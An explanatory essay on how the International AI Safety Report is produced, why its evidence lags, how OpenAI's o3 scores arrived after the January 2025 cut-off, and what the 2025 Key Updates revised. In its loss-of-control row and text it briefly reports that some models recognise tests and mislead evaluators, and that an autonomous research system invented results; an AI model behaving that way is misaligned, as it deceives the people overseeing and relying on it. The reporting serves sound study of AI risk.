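# Key Updates and publication delay in the International AI Safety Report

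## What the International AI Safety Report is and where delay enters

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries, and how people can manage those risks. General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs the report, and the UK government hosts the secretariat that runs it. An Interim Report came out in May 2024, followed by two full editions so far, on 29 January 2025 and 3 February 2026. Between the full editions, Bengio's team issued two Key Updates, which are shorter reports on selected topics, on 15 October and 25 November 2025.

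The team started the Key Updates because, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, AI is "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". That was the first of two updates, and it covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, covered safeguards and risk management. Whether extra publications can solve the problem depends on which steps in producing the report take up the time.

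### Mandate and rules

The project began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Governments there agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, through an independent international report. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver it. The web page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the number of participating nations as 30, while the Carnegie Endowment (2024) counts 28 countries and the European Union. Carnegie supports such an effort partly because experience in climate policy suggests that a shared scientific understanding of a problem is an important first step towards acting together.

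The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document dated 1 February 2024, sets out the working rules. Under these rules, the writers synthesise existing scientific literature, state where experts agree and disagree, stay neutral on policy and make no policy recommendations. The UK government credited similar bodies, including the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, as the inspiration.

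The report's writers may only summarise existing research. They cannot run their own tests when a new model appears, so the report can never be more current than the papers and technical documents it cites. Because the field moves fast, the rules allow writers to cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed. Restricting the report to journal articles would give it firmer sources, but its evidence would be much older at publication.

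The ban on recommendations probably also saves time, because governments that would argue for months over what to do about a risk can comment more quickly on a description of it.

### Who decides, who writes, who comments

The Chair makes the final decisions on the report's scope, its writers, and the wording of the final text. A writing team works under him. For the February 2026 edition, it had over 30 members, with lead writers and chapter leads mostly from universities and research institutes. A group of senior advisers, all established researchers, gives direction and comments.

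Some 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries) each nominate a member of the Expert Advisory Panel. The Panel must meet at least twice while a report is being made, and its members comment on drafts but do not approve them. If the Panel cannot reach consensus, the Chair decides, and members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The Interim Report included a section of such differing views. After publication, Panel members share and promote the findings in their own countries. The Panel's membership has changed between editions. The January 2025 edition listed a nominee from the US Department of Commerce, but the countries named in the February 2026 edition do not include the United States.

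The secretariat recruits writers, convenes the Panel, collates its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It is based in the UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), with more staff at Mila, the Quebec research institute. The UK government has promised to keep it running until the report has a long-term international home.

The UK government says that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the report's content. Taken literally, that is a bit strong, because governments nominate the Panel and AI companies comment on drafts. It is more defensible to say that outsiders can object but only the Chair and the writers can change the text. That arrangement is also a large part of why the report gets finished. Bengio's team produced the Interim Report, with contributions from 75 experts, within six months of Bletchley, and it is hard to see how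 it could have done so if every nominee had held a veto.

### Summits set the calendar

Every long publication in the series has come out in time for a summit. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), described a "snapshot" of current understanding, and governments received it at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), appeared ahead of the Paris summit in February 2025. According to a press release carried by AAP (2026) on 3 February, the findings of the second edition would inform the AI Impact Summit in India later that month.

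The original plan, set out in the principles and procedures, was to publish once in the second quarter of 2024 and again in the fourth. The team met the first target and missed the second by about a month, but still had the text ready for the Paris summit, which suggests that the summit was the real deadline.

Timing publication to a summit puts the report before ministers when the subject is on their agenda and gives its 96 contributors a fixed deadline. But publication then follows the diplomatic calendar, which AI companies do not plan their releases around, and the gap between editions can grow. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the next summit for 21 and 22 June 2027. A third full edition timed to that meeting would appear about 16 months after the second, compared with 12 months between the first and the second.

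### From plan to publication

The February 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) took about a year to produce. Planning, when the team settles the scope, ran from February to July 2025. After wide consultation, the team narrowed this edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It left out topics such as bias, copyright and environmental impact, which the January 2025 edition had covered. For the Interim Report, the Panel itself had helped shape the scope at the start.

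Months of planning mostly do not add to the delay. They fall well before the evidence cut-off, the date after which a report takes in no new research, so they do not make the evidence any older. A narrow scope also saves time later, because reviewers have to read every page. The January 2025 edition ran to roughly 230 pages before its list of references, compared with about 90 in the Interim Report and 155 in the February 2026 edition.

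Next, the writers send early drafts to outside subject specialists. The February 2026 edition acknowledges about 70 informal reviewers by name. Comments are easy to act on at this stage because each chapter is still separate, so its writers can rework it and a specialist in biological risk, for example, doesn't have to read the rest.

The team then puts together a consolidated draft for review by the Panel, the senior advisers (24 of them for the February 2026 edition) and representatives of industry and civil society. About 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies reviewed that edition, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models it assesses. This step surely takes the most work, because reviewers in some 30 countries comment on the same long text and somebody has to reconcile their contradictory comments. Each group of reviewers contributes something different.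 The companies have unpublished knowledge of their systems and can at least point out errors. The senior advisers include people who publicly disagree about how dangerous AI is, so a sentence that survives their review is unlikely to be one camp's opinion. A government whose nominee on the Panel has read the draft will find it harder to dismiss the report as a British or Canadian document.

The writers and the Chair then revise the draft, adopting the comments they find appropriate. The rules require the secretariat to share a near-final version with the Panel, at which point any remaining dissent can be recorded. Copyediting, citation checks, layout and release follow. Some readers wait longer for a translation. The UK government added Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish versions of the January 2025 executive summary on 18 February, nearly three weeks after the English text.

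The procedures set a minimum number of Panel meetings but no time limit for any round of review. The end of the process is easier to date. Writing of the January 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, and the February 2026 edition draws on evidence "published before December 2025", so each was published roughly two months after its cutoff.

That gap is hard to shorten without weakening review. If the writers kept adding new findings until a week before release, the report would be more current, but no Panel member or outside specialist would have read the newest claims. Those claims most need review, because there is little research on new developments and it often comes from the company that sells the product. A Key Update avoids some of this problem by being small. The first lists 18 writers and leads and covers only the areas where the team saw the largest changes.

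### Three delays

The time between an event in AI and when a reader learns of it can be split into an evidence lag, a production lag and the wait until the next publication. This division is specific to this reference and is not an official scheme.

The evidence lag is the time from a development in AI to the first usable research on what it means. On the day a company announces a model, the public usually gets its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to compare models. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has more than 2,500 expert-written questions in over 100 subjects. These scores are limited evidence of how well a model works in practice, because its training data may have included the questions and exam questions are more clearly defined than real work. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and performance in practice the "evaluation gap".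 Closing it requires slow studies with real users and real tasks.

Debates about what a new model's results mean also involve inference scaling and time horizons. Inference scaling is giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem, to improve its answer. This raises the cost of each answer and makes scores harder to interpret, because the same model can do better or worse depending on how much the tester spends. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues put the best 50% time horizon, on a set of software and reasoning tasks, at over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. The time horizon depends on the success rate chosen, because a model that completes two-hour tasks half the time will manage only shorter ones at an 80% success rate.

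The production lag is the time from the evidence cut-off to publication, about two months for each full edition. OpenAI announced results for its o3 model during the first of these lags, and Bengio discussed them in a separate Chair's note at the front of the January 2025 edition.

The wait until the next publication is the time between one release and the next. It was about a year for the full editions.

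How the delays add up depends on luck. Write *E* for the evidence lag, *P* for the production lag and *W* for the wait. If usable research on a development appears just before a cut-off, the development reaches readers after

*E* + *P*.

If the research appears just after the cut-off, it has to sit out the production of an edition it cannot enter and then the whole wait for the following one, which makes

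*E* + *P* + *W*.

Using the rounded values above, if the report were published only in full editions, the unlucky finding would reach it about 14 months after first appearing, and the lucky one after two months. The wait is by far the largest part of the delay that the team controls, which is the arithmetical case for Key Updates.

The age of evidence is the time from the evidence cut-off to the day someone reads the report. It equals *P* on the day of publication and grows by a day every day, so someone who opens a full edition just before the next one comes out is relying on evidence at least *P* + *W* old. Because few policymakers read such a report only in its first week, the age of evidence is a fairer measure of staleness than the production lag.

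Publishing more often shortens *W*, and narrowing the scope or using fewer reviewers shortens *P*. Bengio's team cannot shorten *E* by changing its timetable, because *E* depends on how quickly researchers study new systems and how much developers let them see. If the team publishes soon after a development, it may have only the developer's own scores to report.

### The evidence dilemma

The evidence lag leaves policymakers in what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious damage.

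Faster publication can prevent a government from waiting for evidence that researchers have already produced, or from relying on a finding that they have since overturned. It does not resolve the dilemma, however. In January 2025, even a weekly report could not have included o3's performance on open-ended, real-world tasks, because there was no public information about it.

A later cut-off also helps more with some risks than with others. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe robust empirical evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, and a few more months can bring useful new data on these. For risks that may arise from future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. For these risks, a government may have to choose between acting early and waiting, even if the cut-off is recent.

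## The January 2025 edition and OpenAI's o3 results

Writing for the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, and new evidence appeared within weeks. On 20 December, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, in the last of its "12 Days of OpenAI" livestreams. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January. The report came out on 29 January 2025, 40 days after the o3 announcement.

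Almost nobody outside OpenAI could try o3 at that point. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, correctly guessed from the livestream's title, "Early evals for OpenAI o3", that the public would not get a model to use. Safety researchers could apply for early access until 10 January. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company planned to launch a smaller version, o3-mini, around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after that. The full model did not appear until 16 April. While the report was being finished, outsiders knew o3 mostly through its reported scores.

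### The announced scores

Four of the tests matter most here, because Bengio later charted them in the report.

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few inputs with their outputs, works out the rule and applies it to a new input. François Chollet created the test to measure how well a system adapts to tasks it has not seen before, and language models did very badly on it for years. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 5%. The best score before o3 came from a purpose-built system. Jeremy Berman built it by combining the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with genetic algorithms and a code interpreter, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*.

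Expert mathematicians wrote several hundred original problems for FrontierMath, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. SiliconANGLE (2024) put the previous high score at about 2%.

SWE-bench Verified tests software engineering by having models solve real problems that developers posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* reported that o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than its predecessor, o1. The nearest rival in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future* was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

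AIME 2024 is that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for elite students. o1 had already done well on it.

| Test | Best earlier score | o3 in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 53% (Berman's system); 32% (o1) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power |
| FrontierMath | about 2% | 25.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.8% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 71.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 83.3% (o1) | 96.7% |

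Of these, only the ARC-AGI scores had an outside check. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, measured them on 100 private puzzles and explained the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It ran o3 in two settings, with 6 attempts at each puzzle and with 1,024. Across the 100 puzzles, the first setting used 33.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) and the second used 5.7 billion. Both used roughly 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computing power went into more attempts of the same length, which raised the score by 11.8 points. Using the price OpenAI later set for a related model, ARC Prize now estimates that each puzzle cost $26 in the first setting and $4,560 in the second, compared with about $5 to pay a person to solve one.

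Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He also wrote that o3 was not AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as broadly capable as a person), that it failed some puzzles people find easy, and that early tests suggested it might score below 30% on a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. This is the intended use of those puzzles, but it complicates the comparison with GPT-4o, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

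The FrontierMath score was less well supported. OpenAI ran the test itself and had paid for the problems. Fortune (2025) covered the controversy on 21 January, eight days before the report came out. Epoch AI, the research institute that built the test, explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch was still finalising that set. The Decoder reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. None of this is evidence of cheating, but anyone who cited the 25% score in January was relying on OpenAI's own account of the result.

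### The Chair's note

Bengio addressed the o3 results in a two-page note before the key findings. He called them "early test results" and said they indicated much stronger performance than any previous model had shown on some of the field's hardest tests. On some of these tests, o3 outperformed many human experts, but not all. He described the ARC-AGI result as a breakthrough on a test that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently".

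It is unusual for the chair of an official assessment of AI capabilities to open by telling readers that his own expectations had been wrong, in this case on a point that came up after his team had stopped writing. The admission probably did more to convey the uncertainty than another paragraph of caveats would have.

He was more cautious in his conclusions, calling the results evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". In his view, they also suggested that inference scaling, despite its cost, might overcome limitations of earlier models. He saw a need to understand how developers' growing use of AI might speed up AI development.

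Bengio's note cites R1 in a single sentence, as a sign that researchers were succeeding in making inference scaling cheaper. It arguably deserved more. At thousands of dollars per puzzle, o3's best ARC-AGI performance was of little use to a criminal or a small company. If the same technique became cheap, many more people could use it, for good or ill. The two late developments therefore mattered more together than separately. The mention of R1 also means that Bengio was still working on the note in January, when the evidence in the chapters was already more than a month old.

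In the note, Bengio wrote that readers should take the report's risk assessments "with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities since the report was written". He said earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of risks such as cyber and biological attacks, and that o3 might also affect labour markets, loss of control and energy use. He added that the same capabilities could help to protect people. But there was no evidence yet of o3's real-world effects, and no information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

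The team also added footnotes directing readers to the note. They appear beside the key findings on current capabilities, future progress and the evidence dilemma, and at the start of the sections on current and future capabilities.

The note's chart shows o3 far above earlier models on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, and the caption mentions that o3 benefited from extra computing power. The note's one real gap is that Bengio did not mention that OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles or that it owned most of the FrontierMath problems, though both facts were public by 21 January. His conclusions were tentative enough to hold despite the omission, but readers are likely to remember the chart.

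### What o3 overtook in the main text

o3 clearly overtook the scores in the section on current capabilities. The writers had reported a best result of 45% on a high-quality subset of SWE-bench in August 2024, and 70% for an early version of o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions, which was about as good as experts with doctorates in the relevant fields. OpenAI put o3 at 87.7% on the same science questions. The writers placed o1 at the 89th percentile of human competitors on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, o3's rating would put it among the best 200 in the world.

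o3 also changed the balance of an argument. The main text gives a good deal of space to researchers who doubt that language models really reason. One study found that o1-preview's accuracy on primary school word problems fell by 17.5% when the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences, and some scientists argued that AI still lacked human abstract reasoning. The writers said that expert opinion was mixed. Chollet had been a prominent doubter, and he now wrote that o3 had fixed a basic limitation of earlier language models, their inability to recombine what they know when they meet a new task. His view doesn't settle the matter, but a section written in January would surely have had to include it.

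The International AI Safety Report had named ARC-AGI among the difficult reasoning tests on which some systems had done well without a chance to memorise the answers. So Bengio was presumably surprised by how quickly and how far the score rose.

The January 2025 edition also listed things that most experts agreed AI could not yet do, such as perform useful household work with robots, consistently avoid false statements, or carry out multi-day programming or research projects alone. OpenAI's announcement did not contradict these claims, because none of the tests measured those abilities.

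Inference scaling was already in the text too. The writers explained how o1 gained from producing a long "chain of thought", in which a model breaks a problem into steps before answering. They called this a potentially more effective way of scaling than training ever larger models. They also cited two studies in which capabilities rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing power spent on each problem. In symbols, if *S* is the score and *C* the computing power, then

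*S* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*,

where *a* and *b* are constants. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points, *b*. ARC Prize's two settings differed by a factor of about 172, whose logarithm is 2.24, and the scores differed by 11.8 points. That gives a *b* of about 5.3 points for every tenfold increase. Two measurements can't confirm a curve, and no score can rise past 100%, but this is the pattern that the writers had described, with steady gains at a steeply rising cost. Someone who had read that passage in early December had good reason to expect a model like o3, if not so soon.

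The International AI Safety Report said that capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years, and that expert opinion and the available evidence supported each possibility. This forecast is harder to judge because almost any result, including o3, would fall within its range. The range accurately reflects disagreement among experts, but it gives policymakers little idea of what to plan for. The Chair's note was more useful because it showed which way the newest evidence pointed.

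OpenAI's o3 results made the report's figures out of date and weakened the sceptical side of one debate, but the report's explanation of how AI was improving still mostly held.

### The case for waiting

Bengio could have reopened the chapters to add passages on o3, but these would have needed outside review, and the writers would have had very little to say. They could have replaced o1's scores with o3's, but the chapters on cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control rely on other evidence, such as whether a model can find an unknown flaw in widely used software or help someone plan the production of a pathogen. OpenAI's announcement did not include such evidence.

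The team could instead have postponed the whole report until better evidence arrived. On 16 April, 11 weeks after the report came out and well after the Paris summit in February, OpenAI (2025) published its system card for o3, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. The system card also introduced another new model, o4-mini, so a team that had waited for o3 would then have faced the same choice about o4-mini.

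Rewriting the risk chapters to account for o3 would not have helped much, because the missing information was held by OpenAI or did not exist yet. The serious argument for rewriting them is an example of the evidence dilemma: if o3 had turned out to be dangerous, governments would have gone to Paris with chapters that did not account for it and a note that could not rule the danger out. Giving independent testers earlier access to o3 would have done more to address this problem than extending the report's deadline.

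### Independent tests of the released model

Tests in April 2025 strengthened the case for caution. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released version of o3 scored 41% on the private ARC-AGI puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The scores reported in December 2024 had been 75.7% and 87.5%. At the high setting, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because earlier answers were more often correct, and it therefore judged the sample unrepresentative. On ARC-AGI-2, the model scored under 3% at both the low and medium settings.

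The drop occurred mostly because ARC Prize was testing a different product. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was not the December model, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and it accepted images as well as text. Customers could not get as much computing power as o3-preview had used. OpenAI also said that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI, although some indirect exposure was likely because many of the puzzles are public. ARC Prize did not determine how much each change contributed to the drop.

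o3's score on FrontierMath fell similarly. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the released model scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test of 18 April, compared with OpenAI's 25% in December. Both the model and the problems had changed. Epoch AI explained in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI had used 180 problems from a November 2024 version of the test, while Epoch used 290 from a February 2025 version. Epoch, which had no part in OpenAI's runs, added that OpenAI might have given its model more computing power or a better scaffold, meaning the software around a model that helps it plan and use tools.

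OpenAI's December chart had shown two bars for o3 on FrontierMath, and the lower one, at under 10%, was close to Epoch's result. The 25% may well have accurately reflected what the model could do with a great deal of help, but it was a poor guide to the performance customers would get four months later.

Neither FrontierMath figure is exact. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%). OpenAI and Epoch had both measured o3 on earlier versions.

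*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by an employee of the European AI Office in a personal capacity, had already argued that people were making too much of the headline number. The employee had given models competition problems for 14- and 15-year-olds and found that the models seemed to go round in circles.

The December announcement did reflect real progress. At the medium setting, the released o3 scored 21 points more than o1's best on ARC-AGI and matched the record held by Berman's purpose-built system. ARC Prize called it the strongest publicly available model it had tested. Its 10% on FrontierMath was about five times the old record of 2%. Bengio had said that the results pointed to continued rapid progress and that nobody yet knew what they meant in practice, and the April tests support both statements. If the report had rebuilt its capabilities chapter around the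 December scores of 87.5% and 25.2%, its writers would have spent part of the spring explaining why the released model scored so much lower.

### The limits of a note, and of one case

The International AI Safety Report said in its section on cyber risk that AI had shown it could handle hacking tasks of low and medium complexity. In its section on biological risk, it said that one company had raised its rating of its best model from "low" to "medium". The note told readers to keep in mind that capabilities had grown since then, but readers could not learn from it whether AI could now handle difficult hacking tasks, or whether "medium" was still right. An official relying on those sections for a decision knew that the assessment might be too low, but had to guess by how much.

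Doing better would have required finding studies of o3 on those tasks, asking specialists to check the new passages, and making sure the changes agreed with the rest of a very long report. That work belongs in a new publication, and it cannot be done until the studies exist.

It is also hard to tell from this episode how often important news will arrive between a report's cut-off and its publication. o3 and R1 both arrived during the 55-day production lag, but o3's timing was partly due to OpenAI's preference for a December launch event, and a report with a different cut-off could have missed it or included it. The frequency also depends on what counts as important. By the day of the o3 announcement, Willison could already name reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek and Google that had followed o1 since September, and Bengio did not single out any of them in his note. Counting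 only events that led to a Chair's note would leave out developments whose significance became clear later, and those developments may damage a report the most.

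## What the two Key Updates of 2025 changed

In October 2025 Bengio's team returned to hacking and biological weapons, the subjects that the Chair's note had left unclear. The two Key Updates replaced many test scores and recorded a shift in how leading AI companies treat biological risk. On most other subjects, they added evidence but left the writers' January judgements unchanged.

### Production and choice of topics

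| | October update | November update |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 15 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 |
| Subject | Capabilities and risk implications | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Pages, with references | 32 | 28 |
| Writers, including leads | 18 | 13 |
| Senior advisers | 23 | 23 |
| Outside commenters thanked by name | 5 | 3 |
| References | 168 | 175 |

References fill about ten pages of each update, so an official could read either text in about an hour. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of both updates, with the same senior advisers and nine of the same writers. The rest of the group changed with the subject. Seven writers left after October, including one from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Stephen Casper of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley joined for the update on safeguards.

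The Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback on both updates, but it is less clear who else did. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio listed 19 civil society organisations and 14 companies as reviewers, but neither update has such a list. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources credits four Australian contributors from civil society and industry, including the Gradient Institute, in *First key update* (2025). Its page for the November update, *Second key update* (2025), lists the same four without describing what they did. Some outside organisations evidently took part, but the updates don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic commented on passages about their own models.

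The shorter process missed two small errors. The October update's section on jobs cites two studies as evidence that AI made software developers more productive. But in one of them, an experiment by METR, a research institute that measures what AI systems can do on their own, developers took 19% longer when they used AI. The update describes this experiment correctly a few pages earlier. In the November update, the reference for China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 leads to a Californian law, SB 53. Neither error affects a conclusion, and a 230-page report surely contains slips too, but one more round of checking would probably have caught both.

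The press release for the October update, AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), promised policymakers an updated synthesis of the literature. In PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio justified the update by the speed of the field, saying that capabilities had evolved "rapidly and consistently" since January. His team also chose the topics by how much had changed.

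AAP's November press release, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), repeats the October reason almost word for word. In the update itself, Bengio and his writers added a more specific reason, which was that recent gains in capability had prompted developers to take stronger precautions and the team wanted to assess how effective those were.

Both updates cover far less than the January 2025 edition. That edition had separate sections on 13 risks, and the October update covers four of them: cyber attacks, biological weapons, jobs and loss of control. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration, the gap between countries in AI research, fake content that harms individuals, and unreliable answers as a risk in their own right. It mentions manipulation of public opinion only in one sentence of the introduction, on laboratory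 studies of how AI influences beliefs. It also has no equivalent of the January projections of how much computing power developers would use by 2030.

The November Key Update left out ways of protecting privacy, which had a section in the January edition. It also left resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for the next full edition.

A topic may be missing from the Key Updates because nothing important had changed or because the team had no room for it, but the updates give no reason. Some topics, such as copyright, are also missing from the narrower *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the January 2025 report is still the series' latest full treatment of them.

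### Estimating the evidence cut-offs

Neither Key Update gives a cut-off date for its evidence. The newest source in each reference list allows a rough estimate, because the writers can't have finished the update before that source appeared.

The newest clearly dated source in the October update is a September 2025 preprint by Hassan and colleagues on software engineering with AI agents. All the other preprints date from August or earlier, and the update reports its score for Humanity's Last Exam "as of August 2025". One journal article is dated 2026, the year of its printed issue, but it was already online. Several web pages and reports are dated only 2025, so some of them could be later than September. The cut-off therefore fell in September or later, which puts the production lag at six weeks or less.

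The lag for the November update is harder to estimate. The update's newest source is a preprint by Lüdke and colleagues on automated attacks against language models, which appeared at the start of November, about three and a half weeks before publication. Leo Schwinn, who co-wrote the preprint, is one of the three commenters the team thanks, and he may well have suggested it while reviewing an otherwise finished draft. That would be proper, but it would make the preprint's date a poor guide to when the writers last searched the literature. The next newest preprints date from October, which would mean a lag of four to eight weeks.

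The January edition took about eight weeks from cut-off to publication. A Key Update was probably faster, but the evidence for a large time saving is weaker than the newest references suggest. The more certain benefit was that readers did not have to wait until February 2026.

### The October update against the January edition

Comparing the January and October wording shows what the team revised, but not whether the revisions were correct, which depends on later evidence, or whether any official read them.

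In the table, a new figure means that an update replaced a number. A new risk judgement means that someone responsible for the risk now treats it as more or less serious. Every other entry is new evidence for a judgement that the update kept.

| Topic | January 2025 | October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tests | Best score of 45% on a subset of SWE-bench | Over 60% on SWE-bench Verified | New figure |
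| Biological weapons | One company raised its rating from "low" to "medium" | Three companies added safeguards because they could not rule out serious help to attackers or saw early warning signs | New risk judgement |
| Cyber attacks | AI handles tasks of low and medium complexity; effect on attackers and defenders unclear | AI finds 77% of planted flaws in a contest; effect still unclear | New evidence, old judgement |
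| Jobs | Many people could lose jobs; new jobs may offset this | Little overall change in jobs or wages | New evidence, old judgement |
| Loss of control | Broad consensus that current AI lacks the necessary capabilities | Some models recognise tests and mislead evaluators in laboratories | New evidence, old judgement |

#### Reasoning models and test scores

The largest change in the October Key Update was in how it explained AI progress. In January, Bengio's team attributed recent progress mainly to training larger models on more data, and described reasoning models as a promising addition. By October, the team attributed most of the progress to reasoning. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article in Transformer, the team described reasoning models as tools that millions of people now used every day.

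According to the update, developers give a model problems with checkable answers after its initial training and reward it for getting them right, a technique called reinforcement learning. The model learns to write out intermediate steps because answers reached that way are more often correct. Inference scaling, which Bengio had singled out in his note on o3, adds to the gain, though the update's running text does not mention o3. If progress now comes largely from these methods, the size of a training run has become a less reliable sign of what a model can do. Size still mattered somewhat, since the four largest training runs on record all produced models published in 2025.

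Mathematics gives the clearest example. The January International AI Safety Report stated that o1 scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. In July 2025, several models reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad itself, solving five of the six problems under competition-like conditions.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from under 5% for models of early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025. However, an analysis by FutureHouse, a research organisation, states in its title that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. The Key Update cites this analysis as one of three sources for the remark that evaluation has "known shortcomings", then charts the scores without further comment.

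The coding scores are harder to reconcile. The best result in the January report was 45%, from August 2024. In October the team wrote that top models solved over 60% of SWE-bench Verified, up from about 40% in late 2024, but a record can't fall from 45% to 40%. The o3 score that Bengio had charted in January, 71.7%, was also well above what "over 60%" suggests. Most likely, the scores came from different testers. The October chart uses data from Epoch AI, which runs models in its own setup, while companies report results with whatever scaffold suits their model best. Each series may be sound, but a sentence explaining the difference would have helped readers, who could otherwise compare the two publications and conclude that AI had become worse at programming.

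The writers were more careful about what the coding scores mean. They cited researchers who found that models reproduced up to 35% of the text of SWE-bench Verified problems word for word, compared with 18% for similar tests. This suggests that the models had seen the problems in training. On a newer test designed to avoid this problem, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones without outside tools.

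The Key Updates were weaker on the debate over whether reasoning models really reason. According to the October update, these models' performance can fall by as much as 65% when testers rephrase the questions. That figure comes from an October 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues, which predates the January cut-off and nearly all reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about the models of 2025. A newer paper by Shojaee and colleagues is better evidence for the sceptics, because in its tests reasoning models failed above a certain level of complexity even with enough computing power.

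#### Agents and everyday work

The January report said that AI assistance made software developers more productive, with estimates from 8% to 56%. The October Key Update changed that judgement, which concerned a benefit of AI rather than a risk, and called the evidence mixed. Experiments at large companies found that developers with AI completed 26% more tasks, and that less experienced developers gained most. METR's experiment, which found a 19% slowdown, involved 16 experienced developers working on large projects they already knew well. Both findings can be true, since developers who know a codebase thoroughly have less to gain from an assistant without that knowledge.

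For AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, the old judgement mostly held. In January the best agents completed nearly 40% of a set of 77 tasks and tended to fail when a task needed many steps. The October time horizon of over two hours indicates progress on that weakness. But in more realistic settings the results were still poor:

- In a simulation of customer service, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks.
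- In a simulated small software firm, they completed 30% of 175 tasks.
- On open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time.

An official worried about sudden automation would learn more from these numbers than from the Olympiad results. The same pattern appears in science. Researchers were clearly using AI to write, since it left traces in the style of at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. But when Beel and colleagues evaluated a system meant to do research by itself, many of its experiments failed and some of its results were invented.

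#### Biological and cyber risks

The October update nearly settled whether January's "medium" rating for biological risk still held. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released a model with extra protections because of the knowledge it might contain about biological and other weapons.

The scientific evidence had also grown. The January report described a model that sometimes wrote better plans relevant to biological weapons than experts with internet access. The October update cited a test by Götting and colleagues on solving problems in virology experiments, in which models outscored 94% of the experts who took it. The writers acknowledged that answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory, and that many of the studies lacked peer review or independent replication. They concluded only that AI "could soon" help people develop biological weapons, which was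 a less firm change of judgement than the companies had made.

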